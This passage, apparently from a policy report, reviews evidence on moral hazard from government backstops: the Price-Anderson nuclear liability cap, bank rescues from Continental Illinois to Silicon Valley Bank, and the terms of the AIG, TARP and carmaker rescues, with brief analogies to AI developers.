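| 2008 | Engineering studies | not estimated | $0.6 million |

Estimates of the subsidy from a liability cap can depend more on the assumed size of the worst accident than on anything else. Heyes and Liston-Heyes applied their method to a Canadian reactor with a cap of C$75 million and tried several worst cases, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year. The estimated subsidy rose from C$0.67 million a year for a worst case of C$1 billion to C$164 million a year for a worst case of C$100 billion.

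It is also unclear whether premiums reveal much about the risk of rare disasters. In 1987 Dubin and Rothwell calculated that insurers' prices implied a risk at least thirty times the NRC's estimate, unless the insurers' overheads were enormous. *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, a paper in the NRC's files, concluded that the insurers' implied estimates were more accurate than the government's. Anthony Heyes later doubted the whole approach. He had corrected an earlier premium-based estimate but did not think his own figure was any closer to the truth. In the magazine *Regulation* (2002), he called both unreliable because nobody at an insurance company knows the true odds either.

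The industry has fought hard to keep the subsidy, which is puzzling if it is as small as the later estimates suggest. Heyes took the lobbying as a sign that the industry thinks the subsidy is large. Another explanation is that these estimates price the missing insurance at its average cost, while a company may care much more about a tiny chance of ruin, especially if no insurer will cover that risk at any price.

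### Did the cap make operators careless?

In theory, a cap weakens the incentive to prevent an accident and, as Heyes and Liston-Heyes point out, to stop one from getting worse once damage has passed the limit. A company's insurers pay for the first $500 million of damage. Above that, the pool adds to the effect, because a company with one of the 95 reactors pays only about one cent of each dollar of damage, even if the accident happened at its own plant.

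The Supreme Court considered the moral hazard argument in 1978, in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. A lower court had struck down the Act, partly because it thought the liability limit encouraged irresponsibility about safety. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that the limit left the strict licensing process unchanged and that the utility itself would probably suffer the largest losses in an accident. It also found that the limit was a rational way to encourage private investment, and that the $560 million fund and Congress's promise of further help were a fair substitute for the right to sue.

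Nine months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The licensing process had not prevented the accident, but the court was right that the owner would lose most. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, whereas the clean-up took about 12 years and cost $973 million. The owner also lost the reactor, and state regulators did not let it earn a return on the undamaged reactor next door until that reactor restarted in 1985.

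The cap was not to blame for the accident. The owner had far more to lose from a ruined reactor than from lawsuits, and even that risk had not been enough to prevent the accident. The claims also fell well within the private insurance, so a higher cap would not have changed what the owner paid.

Self-interest gives plant owners less reason to pay for a precaution that protects only the public. Lochbaum (2014), in *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)*, gives two examples. The owner of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania spent about $100 million on a fifth emergency generator that the NRC did not require. The generator made a meltdown less likely and paid for itself by avoiding forced shutdowns. After Fukushima, NRC staff recommended filters that would trap radioactivity when operators vent a damaged reactor. Owners did not buy the filters, which cost about $15 million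 per reactor, because they would not protect the plant itself.

Lochbaum, a former industry consultant writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, blames the Act because installing a filter does not reduce an owner's insurance premium. His explanation fits the way the layers work, since a filter matters most in an accident that costs many billions, and the insurer pays only the first few hundred million. Still, two examples cannot show how owners would behave without a cap. Even then, an owner whose company would go bankrupt in such an accident might skip the filter.

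In a 1987 paper, Dubin and Rothwell examined whether larger retrospective premiums would make owners more careful. They modelled when a profit-seeking utility would install safety equipment that the NRC had ordered, without a deadline, after Three Mile Island. The equipment cost up to $17 million, grew cheaper with time, and cut the yearly chance of an accident from 0.03% to 0.027%. With the $5 million premium then in force, the utility would wait 3.8 years. Raising the premium to $105 million would shorten the wait only to 3.4 years. But if installing the equipment earned the utility a 30% discount on the larger premium, the wait would fall to about six months.

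These results rest on assumed costs and probabilities, and assume that utilities cannot pass the premium on to their customers. They suggest that how premiums vary with risk can matter more than their size. A Senate bill of the time would have let the NRC charge safer plants less, but it never became law, and all large reactors still face the same maximum premium. The private insurers did adjust their prices for safety, from 20% below the standard rate to 30% above it. On an average premium of about $800,000, the difference between the best and worst operators was only $400,000 a year.

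Congress took a different approach with the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. The department indemnifies them for everything they owe, up to $16.6 billion, so liability gives them almost no reason to be careful. The department can fine them for breaking safety rules, and their staff and directors can face criminal charges for doing so knowingly. These penalties provide some deterrence without threatening to bankrupt the contractor, although fines on nonprofit contractors cannot exceed their management fees.

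### Inspection by rivals after Three Mile Island

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect and grade each site. A year later they set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a jointly owned insurer that covers damage to their plants. NEIL considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so a poor inspection can cost an operator money. The NRC now requires at least $1.06 billion of this on-site insurance at each reactor site, because it feared after the accident that an owner might be unable to pay for a clean-up.

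The timing suggests that the Act did not create this system, though supporters of mutual insurance sometimes credit it because the retrospective premium makes every operator pay for the worst one's mistakes. Operators had shared that liability since 1975 but had set up no joint inspections before the Three Mile Island accident. A charge of $5 million per reactor was perhaps too small to make them care about safety at their rivals' plants. After Three Mile Island they stood to lose much more, because another such accident might have closed the whole industry. The Act's cap also does not apply to the owners' own property, which NEIL insures.

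Heyes accepts that federal inspectors can stop an operator from skimping on safety even when it has a financial reason to, but he doubts that they always will. He quotes the economist Ralph Winter, who testified in a Canadian court case about a similar cap that the utility Ontario Hydro kept some discretion over safety despite regulation. Winter was sure that the cap made accidents more likely, but said that nobody could tell by how much.

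### What the Act achieved

No American nuclear accident has yet cost the public more than the first layer of insurance. This record, which defenders of the Act often cite, is weak evidence about whether the cap makes accidents more likely. Suppose the chance of an accident costing over $10 billion is 0.8 in a million per reactor-year, the figure used in the subsidy estimates. The present 95 reactors would then have one about every 13,000 years, or about every 6,600 years if the cap doubled the risk. Seven decades without such an accident would be unsurprising in either case. There is also no American comparison group, because every large commercial reactor has operated under the Act.

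The evidence that the Act helped to create the industry is better, though it consists mainly of companies' statements about what they would do without it. The Act also got money to people quickly after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Insurance cover was already available to pregnant women and families with young children when Pennsylvania's governor advised them to leave the area. Adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and later repaid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

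The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, argues in *Position Statement #54* that the Act has benefited the public at minimal cost to taxpayers. It also points out that people with the right to sue a utility may still not be compensated, because the utility may run out of money before it has paid everyone. This is the strongest point in the Act's favour, because a lawsuit against one utility could reach only that company's assets and insurance, while the Act's pool also draws on the owners of every other large reactor.

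Critics reply that the pool is worth less than it appears. Earth Track, a group that studies energy subsidies, notes that owners would spread their payments over about six years and that the pool shrinks whenever a reactor closes. Heyes argues that if the government wants more nuclear power, it should give the industry cash rather than limit its liability, so that operators keep their reasons to run plants safely. Cash would have done little to ease the fears of 1957, however, because General Electric could still have faced a $7 billion claim.

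## What bank rescues from 1984 to 2023 did to risk-taking

Nuclear accidents are too rare to show whether legal protection makes operators careless. Banks get into trouble far more often, and governments have protected only some of them, so economists can compare protected banks with unprotected ones. Most measurements of moral hazard from backstops therefore come from banking and concern financial risk.

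### Continental Illinois and the eleven largest banks

The phrase "too big to fail" became common after the 1984 rescue of Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank that had grown quickly by lending to businesses. Its business loans rose from about $5 billion to more than $14 billion in five years, according to *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"* by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits. When many of those loans went bad, depositors began to withdraw their money. The FDIC insured only the first $100,000 of each deposit, but it promised to support all of Continental's depositors, as Marketplace's *The history of too big to fail* (2023) recounts.

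At a congressional hearing that autumn, the federal bank supervisor C. T. Conover admitted that the government had no way to manage the failure of the largest banks. Many commentators took him to mean the top eleven, which he had just been discussing. Congressman Stewart McKinney replied that the country had "a new kind of bank" called too big to fail, "and it is a wonderful bank", according to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*.

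The FDIC history *Managing the Crisis* notes that shareholders generally lost everything at banks considered too big to fail, while depositors and creditors of equal rank lost nothing. Wiping out the owners does not remove the moral hazard if the state still pays the lenders, as the financing example at the start showed.

Continental is poor evidence that backstops cause recklessness. It had made its bad loans before the FDIC promised anything, and its large depositors ran because they did not count on a rescue. The eleven banks that Conover seemed to be protecting are a better test. *The End of Market Discipline?* (Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, 2022) reviews earlier research on them. Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw showed in 1990 that the eleven banks' shareholders gained from the news. Donald Morgan and Kevin Stiroh found that investors in these banks' bonds paid less attention to risk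 than investors in other banks' bonds, and that the difference lasted into the 1990s. But Mark Flannery and Sorin Sorescu found that by 1991 the yields on American banks' riskier bonds had come to reflect each bank's own condition.

Congress tried to end "too big to fail" with a law in 1991 and tried again in 2010, after the next crisis (Wall 2016, *Notes from the Vault*).

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

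Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders and take no deposits. For decades they were private companies with shareholders and a charter from Congress. Each charter included a $2.25 billion line of credit at the Treasury, according to the Furman Center's *GSE subsidy abuse*. No law promised that the government would repay the companies' debts, and their securities had to state that the government did not guarantee them.

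Many investors treated the debt as government-backed anyway. Brookings (2018) reports that foreign investors, including the governments of China and Russia, held $800 billion of it in the summer of 2008. The two companies could borrow more cheaply than others with similar credit ratings while holding little capital against losses. They used the money to build portfolios of mortgage securities totaling $1.5 trillion. Their credit lines together would have covered a loss of only 0.3% on those portfolios, so investors were relying on help that Congress had never voted for.

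In September 2008 the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and put in about $190 billion, according to the Real Estate Roundtable's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, and the Future of Housing Finance*. Shareholders lost money, but holders of the companies' debt did not. The government still controls both companies eighteen years later.

The case shows that investors can believe in a guarantee strongly enough to lend over a trillion dollars on it, even when a printed statement denies that it exists. It is weaker evidence that the guarantee caused the collapse, because the law also let the two companies operate with very little capital and tied them to a single market, housing. Lehman Brothers, which had no such charter, failed in the same month.

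### Do lenders charge protected banks less?

A large bank may borrow cheaply for reasons unrelated to the state. It can spread its loans over many regions and industries, and investors can sell its bonds more easily. A simple comparison of borrowing costs can also hide a guarantee, because if protection leads a bank to take more risk, the extra risk pushes its borrowing cost back up.

Acharya and his co-authors avoided part of this problem by examining how much more lenders charge riskier borrowers, since lenders who expect a rescue have less reason to charge extra for risk. They studied bonds of 399 American financial firms and 1,778 other companies from 1990 to 2020. They measured risk mainly by "distance to default", how far the value of a firm's assets lies above its debts relative to how much that value usually fluctuates.

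Before 2012, a 10% increase in risk raised the average financial firm's spread, the extra interest it pays over government bonds, by 4.6%. For the largest tenth of financial firms, the increase was only 0.85%. On a spread of two percentage points, the same increase in risk would have added about 0.09 points for the average firm and less than 0.02 for a very large one. Spreads at large companies outside finance did not show this weaker reaction to risk, so size alone does not explain it.

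Spreads also moved when events suddenly changed what investors could expect from the government. After the government let Lehman fail, spreads rose more at large financial firms than at small ones. They fell more at large firms after it rescued the investment bank Bear Stearns, and again after it announced support for the whole banking system. This is persuasive evidence that expected government support affects spreads, because the ordinary advantages of size do not change in a week.

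Investors were still far from certain of a rescue. In late 2008 the FDIC began to guarantee some new bonds for a fee. Sixteen companies in the data had both guaranteed and ordinary bonds on the market, and the spread on the guaranteed bonds was 90% lower. If investors had fully trusted the implicit guarantee, the explicit one would have made almost no difference to the spread.

Anginer (2014) told the Senate that the largest institutions' funding advantage averaged about 0.3 percentage points between 1990 and 2012. That was worth about $30 billion a year on average, and more than $150 billion in 2009.

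In 2014 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) measured the borrowing advantage of important banks in three ways. The simplest compared their bonds with those of other banks. When the IMF compared important American banks only with banks that had borrowed about as heavily, it found an advantage. Without that adjustment, the comparison suggested that they had paid more to borrow than their smaller rivals in most of the previous ten years. People often cite this result as proof that no subsidy exists, but the important banks also had more debt relative to their capital.

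The second method compared share prices with the price of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. The IMF assumed that a rescue saves lenders but lets shareholders lose everything, so share prices reflect only the risk that the bank gets into trouble, while swap prices also reflect the chance of a state rescue. It used share prices to calculate what a swap would cost without state help, and took the difference between that and the actual price as the value of the guarantee. For American investment banks, this value rose after the Bear Stearns rescue in March 2008 and fell to zero in the month after Lehman collapsed.

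The third method relied on credit rating agencies, which publish how much of a bank's rating comes from expected government support. The IMF converted that part of the rating into an interest rate. The agencies are slow to notice changes in policy, so this method is probably a poor measure of the effect of recent reforms.

The IMF reported these ranges for the advantage and its value to the largest global banks.

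| Region | Funding advantage in 2013, percentage points | Value to the largest global banks, 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | at least 0.15 | $15–70 billion |
| Japan | 0.25–0.60 | $25–110 billion |
| United Kingdom | 0.20–0.60 | $20–110 billion |
| Euro area | 0.60–0.90 | $90–300 billion |

The high figures are three to six times the low ones, so the dollar amounts are only a rough guide. The swap method's estimates could even be too low, because governments sometimes rescued shareholders as well.

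The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reached a less definite conclusion in *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014). It estimated 42 statistical models for each year from 2006 to 2013 to compare borrowing costs for a banking group with $1 trillion in assets and one with $10 billion and the same level of risk. The larger group had lower borrowing costs in all 42 models in 2008 and 2009, but higher costs in more than half of them from 2011 to 2013.

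Investors may still have expected rescues despite that reversal. An implicit guarantee is worth little to investors who see no danger of a bank failing. When GAO put the risk levels of the financial crisis into its models for 2010 to 2013, the results suggested that large banks might again have borrowed more cheaply. GAO also warned that its estimates could not separate investors' beliefs about failure from their beliefs about rescue.

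Together, the studies are strong evidence that lenders gave the largest banks a discount during the crisis, but they differ on how much of the discount remained in calmer years.

### What German savings banks did without their guarantee

Cheap funding alone doesn't show that guarantees increase risk-taking, because a protected bank could keep the savings and lend as cautiously as before. The ideal test would remove a guarantee from some banks for reasons unrelated to their financial condition. A European competition case came close to doing this in Germany.

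Until 2001, the state guaranteed the debts of Germany's savings banks, which belong to local governments. Commercial banks complained that this was unfair competition, and in July 2001 the European Union ordered an end to the guarantees. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) compared 452 savings banks with 877 other German banks before and after the decision. The savings banks were useful to study because they were small, whereas a giant bank might have kept an implicit guarantee after losing its legal one.

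The study found that the savings banks cut off their riskiest borrowers. In Gropp and colleagues' 2012 draft, which used the accounts of 87,702 business customers, the average borrower's score on a standard measure of financial health was 7.7% higher after the decision. The average loan was 17.5% smaller, and borrowers paid 0.88 percentage points more interest even though they were safer. The banks that had lent to the weakest customers before 2001 changed the most.

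Germany's recession in 2002 and 2003 should have made the average borrower weaker, and the control group showed no similar improvement. The change also began before the guarantee had fully disappeared. Debts from before the decision stayed protected, as did much of the new borrowing until July 2005. The banks were therefore reacting largely to the protection they expected to lose.

Körner and Schnabel (2013), in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, studied the same reform and reached the opposite conclusion. They agree that it made borrowing more expensive for savings banks, but trace the increase to the regional state banks in the same network, which had also lost their guarantees. They argue that higher costs reduced the savings banks' future profits and that the banks took more risk because they had less to lose. Both results could be correct if the savings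 banks lent to safer businesses but took more risk elsewhere, for example in their investments. On business lending, the Gropp study has the advantage of using the borrowers' own accounts.

### Can a guarantee make a bank more careful?

Körner and Schnabel's explanation relies on banks taking less risk when they have more future profits to lose, an effect the economist Michael Keeley described in 1990. A guarantee lowers a bank's costs and raises its expected future profits, so it could make the bank more careful. Tito Cordella and Eduardo Levy Yeyati argued in 2003 that this effect works against ordinary moral hazard, and that theory alone cannot determine which is stronger.

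A short calculation shows how the two effects compete. Let *c* be a bank's yearly profit, *r* the rate at which its owners discount the future, *p* the yearly chance of serious trouble and *g* the chance that a rescue then saves the bank with its owners in place. The bank's future is worth

*V* = *c* / (*r* + *p*(1 − *g*)).

Suppose *c* is 10, and *r* and *p* are both 5%. Without rescues, *V* is 100, and the owners lose all of it if the bank gets into trouble. If the state rescues the bank half the time, *V* rises to 133. But the owners then lose the bank only half the time it gets into trouble, so their average loss each time is 67, and they have less reason to protect the bank. To make them as careful as before, the guarantee would also have to raise yearly profit from 10 to 15, perhaps by making it cheaper to borrow.

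When profits are fixed, a general promise of rescue always weakens caution in this model. A rescue reserved for shocks that no bank caused, such as a war or a pandemic, could have a better effect, because it would make survival more valuable without sparing owners the losses from their own gambles.

Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, used a fuller model of this kind to find out which effect was stronger among German banks between 1995 and 2006. Their main difficulty was that every rescued bank is already in trouble, whether from bad luck or recklessness, so simply comparing them with other banks would make rescues look harmful even if they had no effect on behaviour.

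"Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard: Evidence from Germany" first estimated each bank's chance of a rescue if it got into trouble, using regional political factors that should affect rescues but not a bank's own choices. It then tested whether banks with a better chance of rescue were more likely to get into trouble, and found that they were. Moving from a low expectation of rescue to a high one (two standard deviations apart) raised the probability of official distress from 6.6% to 9.4%.

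The result depends on the assumption that local politics affects risk only through rescues, which could be wrong if, for example, the same politicians also influence whom the banks lend to. But the data are unusually complete, since Dam and Koetter's 2011 draft covers all 3,517 German banks of the period. In an average year, 8% of them were in distress, and about three-quarters of those received new capital.

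Insurance funds run by the banks' own associations paid for these rescues. Moral hazard can therefore arise even when taxpayers don't fund a rescue, as it can in the nuclear industry's shared pool.

The draft also tested whether supervisors could reduce the extra risk that came from expecting a rescue. Measures aimed directly at managers, such as dismissing them, reduced it, and penalties reduced it less. Warnings and restrictions on a bank's business did not reduce it, though they may have reduced risk in other ways.

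### American banks that received aid in 2008

In October 2008 the American government began buying shares in banks through its Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), accepting some banks' applications and refusing others. Duchin and Sosyura (2014) compared the two groups in *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* and found that the approved banks moved towards riskier loans and securities, while the capital ratios that regulators watch improved.

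Duchin and Sosyura's 2012 draft explains how both could happen. The capital ratios treated many assets of the same type alike, so a bank could replace a safe mortgage with a risky one without appearing less sound. Compared with rejected applicants, approved banks did not lend more overall, but they raised their acceptance rate for mortgages that were large for the borrower's income by 4.9 percentage points. They also put 6.8% more into risky securities and 11.2% less into safer ones. Their ratio of capital to assets rose by 13.6%, but their estimated risk of default rose by 21.4%.

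Some banks were approved for government aid but never took it. Their risk rose about as much as it did at banks that took the money, so the cash itself, or rules attached to it, probably did not cause the change. Repaying the aid also made little difference. The study's proposed explanation is that approval led banks and their investors to think the government would probably help again.

Their comparison may be biased because the government did not choose banks at random and may have approved those that were about to become riskier anyway. To check this, the authors used banks' connections to members of the congressional finance committees, which could affect approval without affecting later risk, and the results held. Rejected banks also became more cautious about mortgages, so part of the gap comes from their restraint. That is still an effect of the backstop, because those banks learned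 from rejection not to expect help.

*Do Bank Bailouts Reduce or Increase Systemic Risk?* (Berger, Roman and Sedunov, 2017) found that aid from the same programme significantly reduced banks' contributions to systemic risk, the danger that one bank's trouble spreads to the rest. This was mainly because the new capital gave banks a cushion against losses. The effect was strongest among larger and safer banks in healthier local economies.

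The two studies measured different things. A bank that makes riskier loans can still do less damage to others if it has more capital to absorb the losses. But Duchin and Sosyura found that the riskier loans outweighed the extra capital at individual banks, so the studies are hard to reconcile fully. Their disagreement matters for judging the rescue as a whole, but it does not remove the evidence that approved banks chose riskier assets.

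### The reforms of 2010 and Silicon Valley Bank

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was meant to convince investors that a large American bank could fail. It gave the FDIC power over resolution, the orderly winding up or restructuring of a failing firm while its vital functions continue. The FDIC can take over the parent company and make its creditors bear losses while its subsidiary banks stay open. If investors believe the FDIC would do this, they again have a reason to watch the parent's risks.

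Acharya and his co-authors found evidence that from 2012 to 2020, lenders reacted to risk at the largest financial firms as strongly as at smaller ones. The earlier difference did not return even in March 2020, when the pandemic struck. The March 2020 result is weaker evidence, though, because the Federal Reserve was supporting whole markets at the time, and investors may have expected help for large and small firms alike.

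Other researchers disagree about how much changed. The same paper cites a 2021 study by Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu, which found that investors thought bailouts much less likely after the reforms. In 2018, Gara Afonso and two colleagues found no change in the prices of parent companies' bonds relative to those of their subsidiaries. The parents' bonds should have become relatively cheaper if investors expected the parents' creditors to take the losses.

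The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules among the major economies, published an evaluation of such reforms in 2021. It concluded that banks had become more resilient and that measures of moral hazard had improved. But it also found that obstacles to winding up large banks remained and that governments had continued to support failing banks.

In March 2023 the United States again protected uninsured depositors, this time at a bank that few people had thought too big to fail. Silicon Valley Bank held the deposits of many technology start-ups and had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Deposit insurance by then covered $250,000 per depositor, but more than 90% of the bank's deposits, by value, were above that limit. On 12 March the government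 announced that it would protect all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank in New York.

The bank's shareholders and bondholders got no such protection, so the rescue does not contradict the finding that bond investors had begun to worry about risk again. But large depositors had run because they feared losing their money, as Continental's had in 1984, and the government then paid them in full. The FDIC recovered its losses on the uninsured deposits through a special charge on other banks. After this rescue, a company treasurer with $10 million in a medium-sized bank has less reason to ask how the bank invests it.

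### How far the findings reach beyond banks

Banks fund loans that run for years with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. If enough customers ask for their money at once, even a sound bank can fail, so each has a reason to withdraw before the others do. Deposit insurance can prevent these runs, but it also removes depositors' reason to care what the bank does. An AI developer's shareholders and most of its long-term lenders can't withdraw their money on demand, so a government has more time to decide whether to help than it would with a bank.

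Banks also run the payment system and lend to one another, so if a large bank closes suddenly, employers may be unable to pay wages and other banks may lose money they had lent to it. The IMF prefers the phrase "too important to fail" because size is only one source of danger. Others are a firm's links to other firms, the difficulty of winding it up and a lack of substitutes for its services. An AI developer whose model thousands of businesses rely on could have all three.

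Banks are especially sensitive to a guarantee because they borrow heavily. If a guarantee lowers interest rates by 0.3 percentage points, a bank that finances 95% of its assets with debt saves about 0.29% of its assets every year, while a company with debts equal to 20% of its assets saves 0.06%. The banking estimates are therefore a poor guide to how much an AI developer would gain, particularly one that raises most of its money by selling shares. The developer's suppliers may borrow much more heavily.

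The evidence from outside banking is mixed. Before 2012, investors in the bonds of large industrial companies did not behave as if they expected a rescue, so size alone was not enough. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac benefited from an implicit guarantee without taking deposits, but they had charters from Congress and a public mission, and politicians wanted their loans to stay cheap. Whether lenders already expect the government to rescue AI developers is a separate question from how a developer would behave once they did.

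All of these studies measured the chance that a bank or its borrowers would fail to pay. None measured whether a guarantee makes a company spend less on preventing injuries to outsiders, because a bad loan rarely injures anyone outside the bank. The banking evidence is therefore much more informative about whether AI developers with a backstop would borrow and build too much than about whether they would neglect safety tests.

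## The conditions attached to rescues in 2008 and 2020

The studies of bank rescues contain little about the terms of the help, which varied widely. Between September 2008 and June 2009, the American government charged one insurer 12% interest and took most of its shares, bought preferred shares with a 5% dividend in hundreds of banks, and put two carmakers through bankruptcy. In 2020 it gave airlines billions of dollars that they did not have to repay.

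### AIG

American International Group (AIG) was an insurer with about $1 trillion in assets. One of its units had sold banks credit default swaps on securities that often depended on risky mortgages. When those securities fell in price, the contracts required AIG to give the banks cash as collateral. *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (Prost and Wallach, 2017), a court decision on the rescue, reports that AIG told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on Friday 12 September 2008 that it urgently needed $13–18 billion. By the end of the weekend, it needed more than $75 billion.

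On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion for two years, secured by most of the company's assets. The interest rate was 8.5 percentage points above Libor, the rate at which banks lent to one another. The contract treated Libor as at least 3.5%, so AIG paid at least 12%, according to the Federal Reserve's *American International Group (AIG), Maiden Lane II and III*. The Federal Reserve's *Report Pursuant to Section 129 of the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act* shows that AIG also owed $1.7 billion at the start and 8.5% a year on any unused credit. The government received 79.9% of the shares, and the Treasury Secretary insisted on a new chief executive.

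Officials had little time to design these terms as a deliberate punishment, although they look like one. Neil Barofsky, the inspector general for the bailout funds, told Congress that officials had expected private banks to save AIG and had prepared no alternative. When the private deal collapsed, they essentially copied its terms. Within days, according to *Statement of Neil Barofsky* (Barofsky, 2010), they realised that the interest was making further cuts to AIG's credit rating more likely, and that such cuts would be devastating for the company. In November the Fed cut the interest margin from 8.5 percentage points to 3 and gave AIG five years to repay. The Treasury put in $40 billion, which AIG used to pay down part of the Fed's loan.

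The banks that had bought AIG's swaps did much better than its shareholders. In November 2008 the New York Fed called eight of the largest and asked them to accept less than full payment. Only UBS was willing, offering to give up 2% if the others did the same. The New York Fed then set up a company to buy the underlying securities at their market value of about $27 billion, and let the banks keep $35 billion of collateral that AIG had already paid. Together these equaled the full face value. If every bank had accepted UBS's 2%, the saving would have been about $1.2 billion.

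Barofsky blames the New York Fed's own decisions for its weak bargaining position. It insisted on treating all the banks alike, so any one of them could block a deal. It would not use its power as a regulator to pressure them, and it thought it would be wrong to threaten a bankruptcy it had no plan to carry out. This is an example of the time inconsistency problem. The banks had no reason to give anything up, because the government had just shown that it would not let AIG fail. They also learned that they could buy protection from a reckless insurer and still collect in full.

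AIG repaid the $85 billion loan with about $6.7 billion in interest and fees. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Receives Payment From Its Final Sale of AIG Common Stock* reports that the government recovered the full $182.3 billion it eventually committed to AIG, plus $22.7 billion. At least $17.6 billion of the gain came from selling the original 79.9% stake, so without those shares the return would have been about $5 billion. The profit doesn't prove that taxpayers received a fair price for the risk, since in January 2010 the Treasury still expected to lose more than $30 billion on its own AIG investments.

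### The Starr lawsuit

Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued the government for more than $40 billion. After a 37-day trial, Judge Wheeler (2015) ruled in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. The United States* that the Federal Reserve Act let the Fed make emergency loans but did not let it take a borrower's shares in return. The Fed had never demanded shares in the 75 years it had held this power. But Wheeler awarded Starr no damages, because the shares would have been worth nothing without the loan.

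Wheeler also thought the terms unjustified, even as a way to discourage moral hazard, because Citibank and Morgan Stanley had borrowed at 3.25% to 3.5%. The comparison is not entirely fair, since a company about to go bankrupt would normally pay more than one that still has other lenders. But he had a point about deterrence, because if the government punishes one firm and lends cheaply to others that made similar bets, owners of other firms have little reason to expect punishment.

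In 2017 an appeals court threw out Wheeler's finding because, according to Prost and Wallach, any claim over the shares belonged to AIG itself, and AIG's board had refused to sue. According to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*, the Supreme Court declined to take the case in March 2018. So no higher court has settled whether the Fed may take shares in exchange for an emergency loan. But an October 2008 law requires the Fed to tell Congress about any "warrants or any other potential equity" it receives for such loans, which suggests that Congress thought it might take some.

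### The bank capital programme

The Treasury had clearer authority to buy shares in banks, because Congress funded its Troubled Asset Relief Program in October 2008. Under the largest part of the programme, 707 banks received $204.9 billion (Lawson and Kulam, 2021, *US Capital Purchase Program*). Most issued preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend and rank ahead of ordinary shares. The dividend was 5% a year for five years and 9% after that.

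Banks with publicly traded shares also gave the Treasury warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a price set at the time of the investment. The warrants covered shares worth 15% of the investment and lasted ten years. On an investment of $10 billion, the Treasury could buy $1.5 billion of shares at the original price, so it would make $1.5 billion if the share price doubled. Across the programme, warrants brought in about $8 billion, and dividends and interest brought in $19 billion.

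These terms were generous. Three weeks before the programme began, Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway had invested $5 billion in Goldman Sachs at a 10% dividend, with warrants to buy $5 billion of shares. Goldman then received $10 billion from the Treasury at a 5% dividend, with warrants on $1.5 billion of shares. Weak banks paid the same 5% as strong ones, so the price did nothing to discourage risk.

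The Treasury had reason to be generous because it wanted strong banks to take the money too, so that accepting it would not mark a bank as weak. On 13 October 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called in the heads of nine of the largest banks, and within four hours all nine had agreed to take a combined $125 billion. Paulson later said he would, if necessary, have told them they had no choice.

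Limits on executives' pay mattered more to the banks than the dividend. At first the limits covered the five best-paid executives at each bank, restricting their severance payments and letting the bank recover bonuses based on false accounts. In February 2009 Congress limited bonuses to a third of total pay, a rule that applied to 25 people at each bank that had received more than $500 million. The same law let banks repay the Treasury without first raising new capital from private investors.

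Five of the original nine repaid on 17 June 2009, eight months after the programme began, and the others wanted to follow. That November, regulators said that banks could leave if they raised at least $1 of new share capital for every $2 they repaid. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and PNC objected, and regulators relaxed the rule within weeks. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators bent TARP rules* describes an official audit that found the banks wanted to escape the pay limits. The dividend was not due to rise for another four years, so the increase can't explain the hurry.

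Wilson and Wu (2012) found in *Escaping TARP* that banks whose chief executives had earned more in 2008 were significantly more likely to leave the program in 2009. Banks with more capital and fewer bad loans also left early, so part of the pattern reflects which banks could afford to repay. Research described by Boston College partly avoids this problem by looking at banks that never took the money. Of 263 publicly traded banks that the Treasury approved, 35 refused, and these tended to have better-paid chief executives. The banks that refused did no worse afterwards than those that accepted.

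Whether this was a success depends on the programme's purpose. Pay limits deterred banks that did not need help and led others to repay sooner, much as Bagehot hoped a high interest rate would. But the Treasury wanted strong banks to join, and a bank that repays too early has less capital if the crisis returns. Duchin and Sosyura also found that the terms did not stop approved banks from moving into riskier assets.

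### General Motors and Chrysler

The carmakers' rescue made lenders bear much more of the cost. In December 2008 the Treasury agreed to lend General Motors (GM) and Chrysler $17.4 billion from the same bailout fund, on condition that they produce plans to become viable. The Obama administration rejected both plans in March 2009. It required GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to resign, and gave Chrysler a month to agree a partnership with the Italian carmaker Fiat. Fiat's chief executive then took charge of Chrysler.

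Chrysler filed for bankruptcy on 30 April and GM on 1 June. In each case, a new company financed by the government bought the useful factories and brands and left many of the old debts behind. Chrysler's secured lenders were owed $6.9 billion and received $2 billion, or 29 cents on the dollar. GM's bondholders gave up claims of about $27 billion for a tenth of the new company and some warrants. GM's old shareholders received nothing. Both new companies were in business within six weeks of the filings. The government had backed the carmakers' warranties so that customers would keep buying.

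Critics object to how the government divided the losses. A health fund for Chrysler's retired union members received most of the new company's shares, although its claims ranked below those of the secured lenders. The Mercatus Center's *The Chrysler and General Motors bankruptcies* argues that federal intervention distorted the process and that ordinary bankruptcy, perhaps with less intrusive public help, might well have saved both companies. But they would have needed tens of billions of dollars in financing while they reorganised, and few private lenders could have supplied that much in early 2009. The bankruptcy court also accepted that Chrysler's lenders would have received less if the company had closed.

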